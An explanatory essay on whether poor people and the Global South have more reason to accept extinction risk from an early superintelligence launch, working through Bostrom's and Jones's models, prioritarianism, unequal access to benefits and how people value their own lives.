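# Whose preferences count in arguments about AI risk: the poor and the Global South

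## What does it mean to say that poor people would accept more risk from AI?

People who debate how quickly to develop advanced artificial intelligence sometimes appeal to the world's poor. One argument for haste is that someone who is hungry or ill has less to lose from AI, and more to gain, than a comfortable person in a rich country, so she should be more willing to take the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch the most advanced AI, given that the launch might kill everyone. He writes that, other things equal, people who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should prefer an earlier launch than people who are satisfied and secure.

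Checking this claim requires first settling who the poor are and what it would mean for them to accept a risk. Other writers appeal to the same people to support quite different conclusions.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom does not define it precisely, because his argument requires only that the system, if it works as intended, could cure most diseases and perhaps reverse ageing.

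An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. Philosophers disagree about how much the lost future matters. On the person-affecting view, a choice should be judged only by the interests of people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, possible people whose existence depends on the choice count too, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction may be worth a long delay in developing AI. Bostrom makes his claim about the poor from the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. A reader who rejects the person-affecting view can therefore accept everything he writes about the poor and still want to wait.

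Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. A prioritarian applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, to each person's welfare and then adds up the results. With the square root, raising one person's welfare from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, while raising another's from 100 to 103 adds about 0.15. This differs from the familiar point that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That point is about how much welfare money buys, while prioritarians give extra weight to the welfare itself. If the poor do have an interest in developing AI quickly, a prioritarian will give that interest extra weight. She would do the same for an interest in delay, because prioritarianism doesn't determine which is better for the poor.

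### The poor and the Global South

The usual measure of extreme poverty is the World Bank's international poverty line, now $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for what a dollar buys in each country. The Bank's *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty* describes the line as the daily cost of meeting basic needs in a low-income country. It was $1 when the Bank introduced it in 1990. The Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people living below the line this year at 811 million, about one in ten. By the Bank's count, 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day.

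The choice of poverty line changes the size of the group more than fourfold, and also what its members have to lose. A family on $8 a day may own a house and a small shop and have children in secondary school. The Bank adds that most people below the higher line are one shock away from falling back into poverty, which could make them more eager for a transformation or more afraid of one. Anyone who claims that "the poor" have little to lose should specify which poverty line they are using.

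The Global South is a group of states, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Most people who live there are not extremely poor. Even if all 811 million of the extremely poor lived there, they would amount to less than a third of the combined population of India and China. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, uses "Global South" for states and institutions, and "Global Majority" for people, meaning communities with a history of exploitation, racialisation or marginalisation. The Global Majority also includes people who are not poor, such as a surgeon in Lagos.

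The poor and the people of the Global South are overlapping groups, but each includes people who are not in the other. A finance minister in Nairobi and a software engineer in Bangalore live in the Global South and are not poor. Such people can be far richer than their poorest compatriots. By the World Bank's figures, more than a third of the extremely poor live in economies with high inequality. Rich countries set their own poverty lines, well above $3, and millions of their residents fall below them. Anthony and colleagues similarly trace much of the harm from AI to imbalances of power that also exist inside Europe and North America. One of their examples is an algorithm for allocating health care in the United States that cut the number of Black patients marked as needing care by more than half.

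When a government in the Global South calls for faster or slower AI, that is evidence of what the government wants. Inferring what people living on $3 a day want requires a further argument.

### Four things that "would accept" can mean

Even when we know exactly whom we're talking about, the phrase "would accept more risk" has at least four meanings, and the claim can be true of the same person in some of these senses but not in others.

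Esnart, an invented example, is 55 and sells tomatoes in a market town in southern Malawi. She lives on about $2.50 a day and has a kidney disease that will probably kill her in three years. Engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence that has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it will cure her, and she will live another thirty years.

Her prudential interest is what would be best for her own life, whether or not she wants it. She can expect 24 more years with the launch (four-fifths of thirty) and three without it. If length of life is all that counts, the launch is in her interest, and would be even at much worse odds.

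Esnart's stated preference is what she says she would choose. An interviewer telephones, describes the gamble and asks whether the engineers should go ahead. She says no, because she won't risk her four grandchildren's lives for the sake of her kidneys.

Esnart's revealed preference is the preference implied by her actual choices. Twice a week she rides to market on the back of a motorcycle taxi, without a helmet, because the minibus costs more. From the difference in fares and the accident rate, an economist could work out how little money she accepts for a small extra chance of death, and might conclude that she is willing to take big risks and would say yes to the engineers as well. But the ride does not endanger her grandchildren, and she is choosing between two bad options because she can't pay for a better one. She has never had to make a choice that put everyone's life at stake, so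 the economist has to extrapolate a long way.

Esnart's informed preference is what she would prefer if she understood the options and the evidence. Suppose she spends a week with people who explain where the one-in-five figure comes from and how far experts disagree about it. They also discuss whether a cure would ever reach a district hospital that now runs out of antibiotics, and how a few years of delay might change the odds. She might then accept a launch if the risk were one in a hundred, but at one in five she would rather wait, knowing that she may well die in the meantime. Nobody knows whether this is her informed preference, because nobody has had these discussions with her.

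So the launch is in her interest, she says she opposes it, her behaviour looks like acceptance, and her considered view depends on the odds. Someone else with the same income and disease might differ on any of these. Each meaning needs its own kind of evidence: a calculation for interests, a survey for stated views, observation for behaviour, and a process in which people learn and deliberate for considered views.

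Bostrom's claim is about people's prudential interests, which he says may differ from their stated preferences. In a footnote he mentions that groups may hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is, that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower timetable than would be best for her own prospects, and that people can misunderstand their own interests. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that ordinary people care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the world not ending. Another participant agreed in reply that people have such preferences.

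This qualification is easy to lose. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, an article in an online technology magazine, says that shorter and harder lives make the elderly, sick and poor "more willing to accept AI risk". But willingness is a fact about what people think, and a calculation of life expectancy can't establish it. The difference matters morally, just as it does when a surgeon has to ask a patient before performing an operation that the surgeon knows would benefit them. If a gamble is in Esnart's interest, someone who cares about her has a reason to favour it, whereas her willingness would be something like permission.

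### Speed, a wider notion of risk, and caution

Bostrom argues for faster AI development by appealing to people's interests. A more common argument on the same side appeals to their attitudes, claiming that worry about AI is a luxury of the rich. In *The privilege of pessimism*, the anthropologist Payal Arora (2025) contrasts a Western "despair towards the digital" with the hope she finds among young people, most of whom live in the Global South and came online through cheap phones and data plans. In an essay for Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated, she writes, "Pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair." Drawing on two decades of fieldwork, from Brazilian favelas to Indian classrooms, she reports that people there experiment with AI because they see it as a new tool against long-standing problems such as corruption and joblessness.

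This is useful evidence about how people treat tools that they can start and stop using at will, but weak evidence about superintelligence. If a student writes job applications with a chatbot, we can infer that she finds it helpful, but not what chance of everyone's death she would accept. The dangers that Arora weighs against hope are surveillance and control. When Abdelsattar (2025), in *'Fear is a privilege'*, an interview with Arora, describes the "existential dread" of Silicon Valley and Brussels, her examples are lost jobs, tyranny by algorithm and the death of truth, not extinction. Arora also isn't calling for a race. She grants that fears about new technology are legitimate, and the introduction to D+C's *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, another interview with her, presents her message as a call to use AI for people and the planet rather than for Silicon Valley.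 Using the slogan to argue against caution about extinction goes beyond what she says.

It is also unclear whether this optimism represents the views of poor people. Young people with smartphones are not a cross-section of those who live on less than $3 a day, and much of the published enthusiasm comes from professionals. In *AI can be a great leveller for the Global South*, a column for the South China Morning Post, the policy adviser Anir Chowdhury credits AI with helping Bangladesh make rapid progress in health care, education and rural inclusion, and demands a seat at the table for the "marginalised Global South". He may be right about what rural Bangladeshis need, but the column gives his view rather than theirs.

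Other writers invoke the Global South to change what counts as an existential risk. Singh and Vale do so in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an entry in a lexicon run by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They object that people usually discuss only the hazard, such as an asteroid, a nuclear war or a runaway machine. The severity of an outcome also depends on exposure (who is in the hazard's path) and vulnerability (how well they can withstand it). Populations in the Global South are often more exposed and more vulnerable, so Singh and Vale argue that events a rich society would easily survive may threaten the existence of a poorer one. Their examples are autonomous weapons that Northern states build and then use in the Middle East and Africa, the loss of outsourced work such as call centres in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic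 waste on which the AI industry depends.

The distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability is a good one, and it would apply to an engineered pandemic as much as to a closed call centre. Singh and Vale's further claim that present risks to Southern populations are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the literature on superintelligence is much harder to defend, because they list harms without measuring them, and the harms they list leave survivors who can recover. One can hold that these harms deserve attention first, because they are certain and happening now, without calling them existential. Using the same word for a ruined livelihood and the death of everyone makes it harder to ask how people would trade one against the other, which is the question in dispute. Singh and Vale also consider reading "the South" as a metaphor for the suffering that capitalism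 and colonialism cause, which gives a third group that matches neither a list of states nor a poverty line. Like Bostrom, they reason about the people concerned without reporting what any of them prefer.

The appeal for caution rests on the idea that if the people who would bear a risk cannot influence it, those who can should hold back. Anthony and colleagues observe that the consequential decisions about AI are concentrated in the Global North, while the effects reach everywhere. Of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance in one inventory from 2020, 58 percent came from Europe and North America. People elsewhere find it hard even to complain, because a technology company's regional office typically handles sales, while the staff responsible for trustworthy AI work at headquarters, often in the United States. ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*, a column on the September 2026 summit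 of the BRICS group of emerging economies, similarly warns that AI without safeguards could "expose societies to risks that are not evenly distributed".

The complaint about uneven risk clearly fits most of the harms that Anthony and colleagues describe, such as traumatising work for content moderators in Kenya, India and the Philippines. But they also report large benefits, including image-recognition tools that have reportedly saved smallholder farmers in Tanzania $100 million by detecting pests. They mostly recommend giving the Global South a larger role in governing AI, and do not conclude that AI should slow down across the board.

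The complaint fits extinction less well, because everyone alive would die and so everyone is equally exposed. But people would not share equally in the gains if things go well, and they don't have an equal say in the decision. Esnart has agreed to neither a launch nor a moratorium, so a few rich governments that halted AI without asking her would also be choosing on her behalf.

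## How does the argument from having little to lose work?

Bostrom's claim about the poor is part of a longer argument about everybody. He first tries to show that people alive today would on average live longer if someone built superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of extinction. He then asks how the best date for building it differs between people who are comfortable and people who are old, ill or poor. The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar view of the poor by starting from how little an extra dollar does for someone who already has many.

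### An operation that might kill the patient

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because a man who puts down the revolver is safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He compares humanity instead to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. Surgery might kill her, but if it succeeds she gets many more years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on how she feels about risk, how much she cares about distant years, how much better she would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

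The comparison fits only from the person-affecting point of view, because nothing in the operating theatre corresponds to the loss of future generations.

### The rule for launching now

In the simplest version of the model, the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, which here is about 1,400 years.

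Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. A person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with the launch and 40 without it. The launch increases her life expectancy as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

Bostrom's general rule also takes account of how good the years are. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40 in the example) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before and q₁ after. Without a launch, a person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and with one she can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The rule follows from comparing the two. Its right-hand side is her acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which she would still gain.

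Poverty enters through q₀. Suppose that life after a successful launch has a quality of 0.9 for everyone. A comfortable person already lives at 0.9, so her quality of life does not change. A poor person lives at 0.3, so hers triples. Bostrom's formulas then give these thresholds, for people who both have 40 years left:

| Quality of life after success | 1,400 years of life after success | 60 years of life after success | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year |
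|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (comfortable person) | 97% | 33% | 44% |
| Tripled (poor person) | 99% | 78% | 81% |

If superintelligence would give people 1,400 years to live, poverty hardly changes how much risk is worth accepting. A life 35 times as long is worth almost any gamble to either person, and tripling its quality raises the threshold for acceptable risk by only two percentage points. But if superintelligence brings better medicine and no cure for ageing, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40, the poor person's threshold is more than double the comfortable person's.

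The last column assumes that people value a year of life less the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom treats as medium, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The later centuries count for almost nothing, so the extension is again modest and poverty again matters. The argument from poverty is therefore strongest if the medical gains are limited or people are impatient. It is weakest in the scenario that makes Bostrom's general argument so striking, where medicine gives everyone centuries more life and they value those centuries fully.

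Illness is different because it changes m₀. Esnart, the tomato seller with kidney disease, has three years left without the launch and thirty if it succeeds. If only length of life counts, her threshold is 1 − 3/30, or 90 percent. A healthy neighbour with the same income, who can expect 20 more years without the launch and thirty if it succeeds, has a threshold of about 33 percent.

### Waiting for better odds

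A real decision-maker could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom therefore lets the probability of catastrophe fall by a constant fraction each year and asks when a launch would maximise expected years of life. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Roughly, waiting pays while the year's improvement in the odds outweighs the chance of dying before the launch.

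Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 60 years left to live does best if the launch comes in 12.7 years, when the risk has fallen to 13 percent. Someone with 40 years left does best with a launch in 9.4 years, at 19 percent, and someone with only ten years left does best with a launch in about four months, at 48 percent. These people can agree on every fact about the technology and still have conflicting interests in when it launches.

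A higher quality of life after success makes the best launch date earlier, but only up to a point. With the same numbers and a 3 percent discount rate, tripling that quality of life cuts the best wait for someone with 40 years left from about 11 years to five and a half. Bostrom shows that however good life after success would be, this person should not want an immediate launch if the risk today exceeds 34 percent, because waiting improves her chances of living to enjoy it. For someone with three years left, the limit is 78 percent. Having little to lose is thus a reason to prefer an earlier date, but a poor person in good health may still do best by waiting for years.

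Bostrom checks what happens when people are averse to gambling with their lifespan. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once, even though it leaves their expected remaining years unchanged. When he includes a typical degree of this aversion, taken from health economics, the best dates move later. In the now-or-never choice, the same adjustment lowers the threshold from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

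### Why the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date

Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer earlier launch dates, for two reasons. People who are likely to die soon under present conditions have little time to wait for better odds, and people whose lives are going badly lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. He says the same dates should appeal to anyone who discounts the future heavily or is less averse to gambling with years of life. His rule gives everyone the same q₁ and m₁, which assumes that the cures are as likely to reach a market town in Malawi as they are to reach California.

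For the sick, one study that Bostrom cites suggests that the first reason carries more weight. In *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998), Tsevat and colleagues asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month, so they rated their present lives at eleven-twelfths of a life in excellent health, or higher. People deciding on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Bostrom uses the finding to show that old people value further life. But it also suggests that a sick person's q₀ may be much higher than an outsider would guess, in which case her interest in an early launch comes mostly from having little time left. A life after superintelligence might be much better than excellent health today, which would restore some of the quality gain.

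Populations in poor countries are young, which complicates the argument. If a typical person in a poor country is 18 and a typical person in a rich country is 42, the poorer person might have more years left and so an interest in a later date. Bostrom answers that, averaged over everyone now alive, people in rich countries still have more years left. The difference is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He expects people in rich countries to keep this advantage even if life expectancy in poor countries catches up somewhat.

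This answer concerns averages, and the remaining gap may not matter much. In the undiscounted example above, someone with 35 years left does best with a launch after 8.3 years, about one year sooner than someone with 40. A healthy 15-year-old in a poor country, with perhaps 55 years left, does best with a launch after 12 years. That is later than the date that suits the average person in the world, so the argument from short lives applies to Esnart but not to her grandchildren.

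### Giving the worse off extra weight

So far the argument shows only that interests conflict. Prioritarianism offers a way of settling the conflict, and Bostrom thinks it favours speed.

Imagine a society with equal numbers of well-off and badly off people. Waiting ten years to launch AI would raise the expected welfare of each well-off person by 2 and lower that of each badly off person by 1. If everyone's interests count equally, waiting is better by 2 − 1 = 1. If the interests of the badly off count three times as much, waiting scores 2 − 3 = −1, so launching earlier is better, as it is for any weight above two.

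Giving extra weight to the interests of the badly off would also strengthen the case for waiting if waiting were better for them. The prioritarian argument for speed therefore depends on the numbers in the previous steps, especially how many of the badly off are close to death.

The best date also depends on who counts as badly off, and Bostrom considers several ways of taking lifespan into account. If having few years left makes people worse off, the old get extra weight and the best date moves earlier. If having already lived more years makes people better off, the young get extra weight and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

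Counting a person's total lifespan, past and future, favours earlier dates in rich countries, because the young there can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and so live longer in total than their elders. In poor countries, high infant mortality gives newborns a shorter expected lifespan than young adults who have survived childhood, and Bostrom says it is not obvious which dates this favours without a detailed calculation. Finally, some people think that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. On that view, the best date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that years after seventy seem less valuable only because of the frailty and loneliness that now come with them, which superintelligence might remove.

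Bostrom does not discuss whether the extra weight should apply to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out. Suppose that a poor woman's lifetime welfare will be 9 if a launch kills her now, 16 if there is no launch and 100 if a launch succeeds. The launch raises her expected welfare if the risk is below 92 percent. A prioritarian who weights prospects (the ex ante view) keeps that threshold and gives her interests extra importance because she is poor. One who weights outcomes (the ex post view) first takes the square root of each possible result, which gives 3, 4 and 10 and lowers the threshold to 86 percent. The worst outcome counts for more because it would leave someone who already had little with even less. Bostrom's argument for speed fits the ex ante view. On the ex post view, concern for the worse off is also a reason to avoid gambling with their lives.

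### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom's note 14 gives further reasons why stated preferences can differ from these interests. People may care about future generations, want AI sooner for glory or profit, or adjust their answers to sound respectable. So a survey of whether poor people want an early launch would neither confirm nor refute his claim, which depends on the actual values of q and m for them.

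Bostrom also considers counting the welfare of a person's loved ones among her interests. An old woman may want a later date for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man may want an earlier one for his parents' sake, and Bostrom guesses that the two roughly cancel. If the old get extra prioritarian weight, the people they love get some of it too. Those people are mostly younger, so the best date moves slightly later.

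He also does not recommend launching as soon as the risk drops below 97 percent. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can work with the finished system, so in his more detailed models the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. His paper also does not address how unequally the benefits would be distributed between countries.

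One of his worries is that if the people who decide when to launch are never very old or very sick, each new group of them may have its own reasons to wait a little longer, and the launch may never come. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

### Safety as something richer people buy more of

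Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), starts from money rather than years of life. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. He calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what the answer depends on.

Using the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. That is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. Jones estimates what a year of life is worth from the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. In the United States it is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000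 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Americans would therefore gain from using the AI until they are rich enough for that figure to reach ten.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich a person already is. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, then climbs slowly, and it is best to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and there is a limit to how good a year of life can be. It is then best to run the AI for four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 percent risk each year, a year's growth justifies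 the risk only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. Americans are already past that point, so they should never switch it on.

In this model, safety is a luxury good, which means people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Someone who can already buy most of what she wants gains little from another $1,000, but she still wants to stay alive to enjoy what she has.

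The same reasoning implies that poorer people would accept more risk. If gamma is 2, Jones's formula makes a year of life worth only two and a half years of consumption for someone who consumes half the American average. At a 1 percent yearly risk, she does best if the AI runs for about eleven years, which carries a total risk of 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for the average American. At a 2 percent yearly risk, the average American would refuse to use the AI at all, but she would still gain from about five years of use, at a total risk of 10 percent.

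Jones briefly draws this conclusion himself, writing that people in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, would be "more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" to live much better. He infers this from the shape of the curve, without data on what anyone in a poor country prefers. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, reports his caution that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive. He worries that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, which is the reverse of Bostrom's worry about who decides.

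The formula also gives implausible results for the poor. With gamma at 2, Jones's figures make the welfare from a year of life equal to 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a fraction of the American average. At one-seventh of that average, about $5,700 a year or $16 a day, welfare is zero, the value Jones assigns to being dead. Everyone poorer than that would count as worse off than dead, including the 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day. Jones does not claim this, and he mentions a reason to doubt that a year of life could ever be worth less than what a person consumes in it. But the formula implies it, so this version of the model can't be used to derive thresholds for the extremely poor.

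With gamma at 1, the formula still works at Esnart's $2.50 a day, and at a 1 percent yearly risk it gives a total acceptable risk of more than half. The direction of Jones's conclusion is plausible, since money matters more to people who have less. But the size of the effect depends almost entirely on a curve he fitted to Americans, and how much people in poor countries value their safety has to be measured.

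### When the benefit is a longer life

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. The extinction risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI, and the AI may reduce ordinary mortality as well as raise growth. If it only raises growth to 10 percent, the highest risk worth taking is 35 percent with gamma near 1, 4.9 percent with gamma at 2 and 1.9 percent with gamma at 3. If it also halves the yearly risk of death, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the thresholds rise to 57, 29 and 26.5 percent. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but lower mortality is, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

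As in Bostrom's formula, poverty matters less when more of the benefit comes as longer life. If gamma is 2 and an AI delivers unlimited consumption at once, the average American should accept a risk of 7 percent, and someone who consumes half as much but is otherwise identical should accept 14 percent. If the AI also halves mortality, the thresholds become 30 and 36 percent. Promising that superintelligence will add centuries to everyone's life therefore weakens the claim that the poor have a special reason to want it soon, unless the poor are also closer to death.

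In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) moves from whether to take the risk to how much to spend on reducing it. He notes that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In his main example, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with varying assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them, typically because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. He places no value on future generations in these calculations.

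Jones fits these figures to the United States and doesn't discuss poor countries, but the model can be used to explore how the results might differ there. Halving the value of a life cuts the best level of spending from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of GDP. If people valued their remaining lives at a fifth as many years of income as Americans do, the best level would be zero. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and suggests extending the model so that each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens. Governments would then have reason to disagree about how much to spend on safety even if they agreed about the danger.

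Bostrom and Jones also both treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. This assumption affects every threshold above. Bostrom says in a note that his probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people killed. But if 10 percent of people die, the survivors can bury the dead and raise their children, while a 10 percent chance of extinction may leave nobody. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two cases are not equivalent, and that taking this seriously could lower the acceptable risk.

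## Do poor people have less to lose from an AI catastrophe?

Bostrom's formula gives a poor person a high threshold for acceptable risk because it compares her hard life now with a long and healthy one after a successful launch. This comparison can go wrong if the benefits never reach her, if she values her present life more than an outsider would guess, or if her life would improve without superintelligence. It also leaves out that a catastrophe would kill everyone she loves.

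### Would the benefits reach her?

Bostrom leaves aside who would receive the benefits, and his formula assumes that a successful launch helps everyone. To relax this assumption, let *a* be the probability that, if the launch succeeds, its benefits reach a given person. If they don't, she keeps her present life. Let R be the value of life after success divided by the value of the life she has now. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, she can expect (1 − x) × (aR + 1 − a) times what she has today. She gains if

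x < 1 − 1/(aR + 1 − a)

When *a* is 1, this is Bostrom's rule. If success means 1,400 years of life instead of 40, at the same quality, R is 35. If quality of life also triples, R is 105. For Esnart, who would get 30 years instead of 3, R is 10. The probabilities in the left-hand column are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance that the benefits reach her | R = 35 | R = 105 | Esnart (R = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
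| Certain | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 91% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 51% | 8% |

When the possible gain is centuries of life, even a low chance of getting it is worth a large risk. So unequal access does not defeat Bostrom's general argument unless that chance is very small.

It does more to weaken the claim that the poor should accept more risk than the rich, because poverty probably lowers *a* as well as raising R. A comfortable person who is certain to benefit has a risk threshold of 97 percent. A poor person whose quality of life would triple has a higher threshold only if her chance of benefiting is above about one in three. If superintelligence offers 60 years of life instead of 1,400, that chance only has to be above one in seven.

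The formula also assumes that someone who misses the benefits is no worse off than before. She could end up worse off if machines take over her work and their owners no longer need anything from her. Suppose R is 35, her chance of benefiting is 1 in 100, and missing out would halve the value of her life. She would then lose on average from a launch, even if it carried no risk of extinction.

Some benefits of AI reach poor people more easily than others. Phones and software already reach many people with little money, including the young people Arora writes about and the Tanzanian farmers who use AI to detect pests. A treatment for kidney disease is harder to deliver, because someone has to make it, pay for it, ship it and give it to the patient. Rich countries routinely used effective HIV drugs for years before most patients in southern Africa could get them.

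Bostrom partly grants this when he discusses medical advances from AI systems just short of superintelligence. He expects that many would have to pass lengthy clinical trials and then take more time to reach people worldwide, so death rates are unlikely to fall much before superintelligence is launched. Yet in his models, everyone's risk of death drops as soon as a launch succeeds. A superintelligence might speed up trials and manufacturing, but some delay seems likely, especially in places with few clinics.

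The argument for speed appeals most to people who are close to death, but they also lose the most if the cures reach them late. Suppose the cures take ten years to reach Malawi, so that *a* is the chance of still being alive when they arrive. If the yearly risk of death is constant, as Bostrom assumes, someone with 40 years left has a 78 percent chance of surviving the wait, and her threshold falls only from 97 to 96 percent. Esnart's chance is less than 4 percent, and her threshold falls from 90 to 24 percent.

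In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, the philosophers Sahebi and Formosa (2025) give reasons to expect the poor to benefit last. Low- and middle-income countries supply many of the minerals and much of the labour for AI, yet Sahebi and Formosa see a "very real risk" that their citizens will miss out on many of the benefits, or that others will use AI against them. They see AI as continuing an older pattern, and cite an estimate by Hickel and colleagues (2022) that rich countries drained $242 trillion in resources and labour from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015, thirty times what the poorer countries received in aid. That estimate depends on what one thinks the labour and materials should have cost. It suggests that the gains from AI won't spread evenly by default, but we can't use it to predict how long a cure would take to reach a district hospital.

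Superintelligence might, however, make sharing wealth very cheap. If it raised world output a hundredfold, 1 percent of the new output would equal everything the world produces today. A government or company that cared only slightly about people in Malawi could then afford to cure everyone there who was sick, and AI doctors might make up for the shortage of human ones.

But the low cost of help hasn't been enough to end extreme poverty so far. On Jones's figures, the average American's consumption would cover the full $3 a day (about $1,100 a year) for about 36 people, yet 811 million people still live below that line. Part of the reason is that war and bad government keep help from reaching people, and those problems might remain when help costs almost nothing. The abundance argument gives some reason to think that *a* would be higher than past experience suggests, but it doesn't justify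 setting *a* at 1.

### Is a poor person's life worth less to her?

The argument from poverty also depends on the claim that a person with a low income has a life that is worth little to her. In the example where superintelligence triples a poor person's quality of life, a year of her present life has to be worth only four months of her life afterward. A low income does not establish that, because income measures what someone can buy, and much of what makes people want to go on living, such as their children, friends, faith and work, is not bought.

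In the study of elderly patients that Bostrom cites, Tsevat and colleagues measured this kind of exchange rate with the time trade-off method, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up for better health. The researchers interviewed 414 patients at four American academic medical centres, along with the relatives and others who would make decisions for them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, the patients had a median age of 84, most had several illnesses, and a fifth were in pain at least half the time. Only 31 percent rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. Still, 41 percent would give up no time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 percent would give up at most one month in twelve.

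On average, patients treated a year in their current health as equal to 9.7 months in excellent health, a value of 0.81. Most gave higher values, but a minority who would have given up much more time lowered the average. Six percent would have accepted two weeks or less of excellent health in place of the whole year. A year later, the surviving patients told Tsevat and colleagues they would give up slightly less time than before.

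The people who would decide for the patients guessed too low on average, but only by about 18 days out of a year. A fifth of them were too low by three months or more. Most were husbands, wives or adult children. A philosopher or economist who estimates how much a stranger in Malawi values her life knows far less about her than these relatives knew about the patients.

The patients' ratings of their own quality of life also accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in how much time they would give up (a correlation of 0.28). This limits what surveys of life satisfaction in poor countries could show. A woman who rates her life four out of ten would not necessarily give up six-tenths of her remaining years to make the rest perfect.

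If poor people valued their present lives, compared with good ones, as highly as these patients did on average, a launch that offered them 60 years of life instead of 40 would be worth a risk of up to 46 percent. That is much closer to the comfortable person's 33 percent than to the 78 percent in the poverty example.

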